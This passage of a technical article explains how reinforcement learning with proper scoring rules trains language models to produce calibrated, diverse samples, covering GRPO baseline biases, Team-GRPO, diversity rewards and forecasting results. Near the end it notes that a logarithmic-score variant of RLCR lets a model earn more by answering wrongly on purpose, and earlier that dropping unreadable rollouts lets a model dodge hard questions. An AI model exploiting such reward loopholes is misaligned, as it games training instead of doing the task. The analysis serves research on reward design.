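which is minus half the gradient of the Brier score for several categories. It is the training counterpart of the two-sample score behind BrierLM.

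A model that computes $P(a)$ directly does not need the other rollouts. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open-source program that rewards a sampled option with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the option's own probability. This also gives an unbiased estimate of half the Brier gradient. According to the paper, when the right option is known, applying the scoring rule directly reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. For a reasoning model, the probability of a final answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, so the other rollouts are used to estimate it.

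A model produces four rollouts on whether it will rain tomorrow, three yes and one no. If it rains, each yes gets $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$ and the no gets 0. If it stays dry, each yes gets $-2/3$ and the no gets 1. With a 60% chance of rain, a yes averages −0.07 and the no averages +0.40, so training lowers the share of yes from 75% toward 60%. Rewarding agreement alone would raise the share.

### What subtracting the group mean does

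GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which is harmless when each reward depends on only one rollout. When rewards depend on the whole group, as here, a rollout that moves away from the others also raises their rewards and therefore the mean, so the subtraction cancels part of its reward for being different. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that a rollout is then effectively rewarded for lowering its groupmates' rewards.

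In the two fair rewards above, the term for the other rollouts keeps only $(K-2)/(K-1)$ of its weight, which gives exactly the plug-in score for a set of $K-1$ members. With a 60% chance of rain, the share of yes answers that scores best is 65% for four rollouts and 61.7% for eight. With two rollouts, the term disappears and the model collapses.

The same happens to Distribution-Aware Reward. A little algebra shows that its credit is $1/(K-1)$ times the fair reward for numbers, plus a constant shared by the whole group. Subtracting the mean removes the constant, so the two methods then train the model identically. The best spread becomes 0.84 of the true spread with 12 rollouts and 0.53 with four, slightly below the figures for the plug-in score before the subtraction.

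For groups of three or more, the fix is to divide the sum over the other rollouts by $K-2$ instead of $K-1$. Developers who already use Distribution-Aware Reward get the same result by computing its leave-one-out credit from the fair CRPS. Park and colleagues give an example that can be worked by hand, with predictions of 3, 4 and 8 and an outcome of 5.

| Prediction | Minus squared error | Distribution-Aware credit | Fair reward | Fair reward minus group mean | Repaired reward minus group mean |
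|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 0.11 | 1.0 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.36 | 1.5 | +0.17 | −0.67 |
| 8 | −9 | 0.36 | 1.5 | +0.17 | +1.33 |

The prediction of 8 is 3 away from the outcome and 5 and 4 away from the other predictions, so its fair reward is $-3 + 9/2 = 1.5$. Its repaired reward is $-3 + 9/1 = 6$, which is 1.33 above the group's mean of 4.67. Squared error ranks this prediction last, but the repaired reward ranks it first because 3 and 4 are both below the outcome and only 8 is above it.

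Gao and colleagues measured how much subtracting the group mean worsens results on survey questions. Their 9-billion-parameter model answers as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the target is the actual distribution of answers there. They tested the reward from *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), which is twice the difference between an answer's target share and its share among the other rollouts. This is double the fair reward for discrete answers, with a known distribution in place of a single outcome. The table compares this reward, with the group mean subtracted, to Gao and colleagues' own method, Team-GRPO, which uses only baselines independent of the rollout. The numbers are squared distances from the survey results on 510 new questions, and the untrained model scored 0.197.

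| Rollouts per question | Arabi and colleagues' reward minus group mean | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.096 | 0.074 |
| 8 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

With two rollouts, training made the model far worse than no training at all, because it settled on the majority answer. With eight, the problem was gone, within the noise between runs. Arabi and colleagues knew of the bias and limited it by using groups of 64. When asked to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, their 1.5-billion-parameter model gave heads 67.8% of the time before training and 4.1% after. They also tried splitting 256 rollouts into four subgroups and giving every rollout in a subgroup the same score, but this did not lower the error, which suggests that it is useful to give each rollout its own credit.

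### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the effect of a fair reward. In a group with both yes and no answers, a rollout that matches the outcome always gets a positive fair reward, and one that doesn't gets zero or less. The rewards take only two values, so after the division their sizes no longer matter, only which is higher. In the group of three yes and one no, each yes gets an advantage of +0.58 and the no gets −1.73 on a wet day, and the signs reverse on a dry day. Plain rewards for agreement produce the same advantages, so the model still drifts to 100% yes.

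Dividing by $K-2$ only partly fixes the problem. With eight rollouts and a 60% chance of rain, a model trained on the repaired reward followed by the division settles at answering yes about 80% of the time.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found the same fault when each rollout states a probability and is rewarded with the logarithmic score of that probability. Qwen3-4B predicted whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms did as well as the version without the division.

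Suppose an event has a 70% chance and all rollouts state something near 70%. If the event happens, the highest statement gets the best score, which pushes the forecast up. If it doesn't, the lowest statement does, which pushes the forecast down. Under the logarithmic score, the differences between rollouts are 7/3 times as large when the event doesn't happen, which offsets its happening 7/3 times as often. The division makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong, so the upward ones outweigh the downward ones by 70 to 30. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that with more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

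For numerical predictions, the division favours narrow forecasts. When the outcome lies in the middle of the rollouts, the two parts of the fair reward nearly cancel and the rewards differ little, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the rewards in the groups that push the rollouts together. For very large groups of normal forecasts, where the plug-in bias vanishes, numerical integration gives a spread about 0.65 times the true one. This is again a calculation, but it suggests that the division could affect Distribution-Aware Reward more than the plug-in bias does at 12 rollouts. Park and colleagues keep the division and count it as an advantage because it lets them use one setting for datasets with very different units. A fixed scale for each dataset would also allow this, without changing the incentive.

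### Truncated, unreadable and dependent rollouts

Many systems exclude unlikely tokens when they sample. If an answer should have a 5% probability and the cut-off removes it, no rollout contains it, so training cannot reward it when it is right. The score also applies only to the truncated samples, so a model could match the true distribution with the cut-off and be too spread out without it. Park and colleagues avoid this by sampling at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, and users need the same settings to get the trained spread.

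Some rollouts contain no readable answer. For discrete answers, Arabi and colleagues treat "unreadable" as one more outcome with a target share of zero, and the fair reward then works without change. Numerical predictions need a fixed penalty instead, because an unreadable answer gives no number from which to measure a distance. When the forecasts match the true distribution, the fair reward of every prediction averages zero over the possible outcomes, however wide the distribution is, so any negative penalty is enough. Early in training, a small penalty may not be enough. A model whose temperature forecasts are all 30 degrees off gets rewards near −30, so with a penalty of −1 it would get a higher reward by writing nonsense. Dropping unreadable rollouts would be worse, because the model could then avoid difficult questions without penalty.

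The derivations also assume that rollouts are independent given the prompt. This assumption fails when a model lists five guesses in one response, because it writes each guess with the earlier ones in its context, and when agents read each other's answers. The fair CRPS can then be exploited in the way Roberts found with weather forecasts. The plug-in CRPS is better for scoring a list in a single response, as it is for any deliberately chosen set. Agents can answer separately first, and the training program can score those answers before any discussion starts.

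### Open-ended writing

If a question has one certain right answer, the fair reward is highest when every rollout gives that answer. The reward encourages a model to keep producing several good proofs or poems only if someone supplies a target distribution over them. Where no sensible target exists, developers add a separate reward for diversity.

These rewards vary mostly in how they measure difference and how they protect quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards a response for its distance from the most similar response in its group, but only if its quality passes a threshold set for the prompt. Because only the nearest response counts, one unusual response can't raise the rewards of five near-copies. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) scores differences in genre, style and tone alongside quality.

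Gao and colleagues tested a third design, in which a response of quality $q_i$ and average distance $D_i$ from the rest of its group gets

$$r_i = q_i (1 + \lambda D_i).$$

The distance is computed from embeddings, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight it gets. For two rollouts at distance $d$, subtracting the mean reward gives the first an advantage of $\tfrac12 (q_1 - q_2)(1 + \lambda d)$. Two equally good answers therefore both get zero advantage, whether they are identical or entirely different. When one is slightly better, a larger distance strengthens the push towards it, so raising $\lambda$ speeds up the collapse. Because the reward multiplies quality by distance, no value of $\lambda$ fixes it at any group size.

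Team-GRPO replaces the subtraction. In groups of three or more rollouts, it credits each rollout with the amount the group's mean reward would fall if that rollout were removed and the others' rewards were recalculated. When the reward depends on pairs of rollouts, this takes no extra calls to a judge or embedding model. In groups of two, the baseline comes from the other rollout and from other prompts.

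They trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on 4,000 user prompts and tested it on NoveltyBench, which takes ten responses to each of 400 open-ended prompts. The benchmark counts how many of the ten are really distinct and computes a "utility" by adding up the quality of the new ones. The figures are averages over three training runs with $\lambda = 2$.

| Model | Utility | Distinct responses out of 10 | Quality of one response |
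|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, 2 rollouts | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, 2 rollouts | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, 8 rollouts | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. The reward model and the benchmark's scorer come from the same family, which could inflate both methods' scores. However, Team-GRPO also came out ahead on utility and distinct responses at both group sizes when Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently judged 100 of the prompts.

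Team-GRPO mostly prevented a loss of variety, since the number of distinct responses barely rose above the untrained model's. The gain in utility came with better quality. A fair score stops rewarding spread once the samples match the truth, but this reward doesn't define a correct amount of variety. Instead, the developer sets how much quality to give up by choosing $\lambda$. That loss was about half a point per response with two rollouts and less with eight.

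### Rollouts that state a probability

A model can also reason about a question and then write a probability, such as "70%". The training program applies a proper scoring rule to that number, so a rollout's reward no longer depends on the rest of the group. Subtracting the group mean is then harmless, and dependence between rollouts does not change the best answer for each one. Because the stated number expresses the uncertainty, the best policy is to state the right probability every time, and any variation between rollouts is noise.

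Strictly proper scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalise particular errors. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five of them in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026). They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by a given date. They gave the model only articles published before the forecast date. Every version used eight rollouts per question and 200 training steps, with no division by the standard deviation and no KL penalty.

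Besides the logarithmic and Brier scores, they tried the spherical score and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the outcome by the length of the vector $(p, 1-p)$. A beta score weights errors by where they fall on the probability scale. Beta(2,8) puts 56% of its weight below a probability of 0.2, compared with 20% for the Brier score and 0.4% for Beta(8,8), which concentrates its weight in the middle.

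The table gives results on 965 new questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The last column is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not.

| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error | Ranking of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
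| None | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Beta(8,8) barely improved calibration. Only 28% of the events happened, so many good forecasts are low, and a rule with almost no weight there does little to reward the model for distinguishing 5% from 15%. The other four rewards did about equally well. Each reward had only one training run, and the amount of text written during training differed sevenfold between rewards. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier versions three times, the two ranked events equally well, and the logarithmic version had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). It was also still better calibrated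 (0.043 against 0.066), although one of its runs was worse calibrated than one of the Brier runs. For most purposes, using a strictly proper score with weight where the forecasts fall seems to matter more than which such score is used.

Models can also be trained to state probabilities over more than two outcomes. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B assign probabilities to eight ranges for how much faster one program would run than another. The calibration error was 0.441 before training and 0.410 after training that rewarded only the choice of the right range. It was 0.416 when the CRPS was added to the reward and 0.335 when the Brier score was added. Surprisingly, the CRPS did no better than having no calibration reward, even though it takes account of the order of the ranges. Even the best version remained badly calibrated.

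When the possible answers are too many to list, a rollout can give one answer and its confidence in it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes such a reward, RLCR, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states that confidence, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. To maximize this reward, the model should always give its most likely answer and state its true confidence, so its answers collapse but the stated confidence still expresses its uncertainty. With the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, the model can get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with an honest 50% confidence averages $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0.

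Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, estimate confidence in numerical predictions without having the model state it. They reward each rollout for being close to the truth, and during training a second network, the critic, learns to predict that reward. The critic's prediction serves as the confidence. It ranked predictions by reliability better than the model's stated confidence did, but a single number for the expected error cannot describe two separate clusters of possible outcomes.

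Stated probabilities avoid most of the difficulties with group rewards, so they are the easier choice when users only want a probability, but they do not guarantee good samples. In Arabi and colleagues' experiments, the untrained model could name the distribution behind a prompt almost perfectly for most families of distributions but could not sample from it. Simulating survey respondents, for example, requires samples that vary correctly, and scoring the whole set trains a model to do that more directly.

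Many stated forecasts from one model are not many independent opinions, either. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among models, using 113 questions from a forecasting tournament. The best combination took two forecasts from a specially trained GPT-OSS-120B and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third best alone, but removing it hurt the combination most because its errors were the least similar to the others'.
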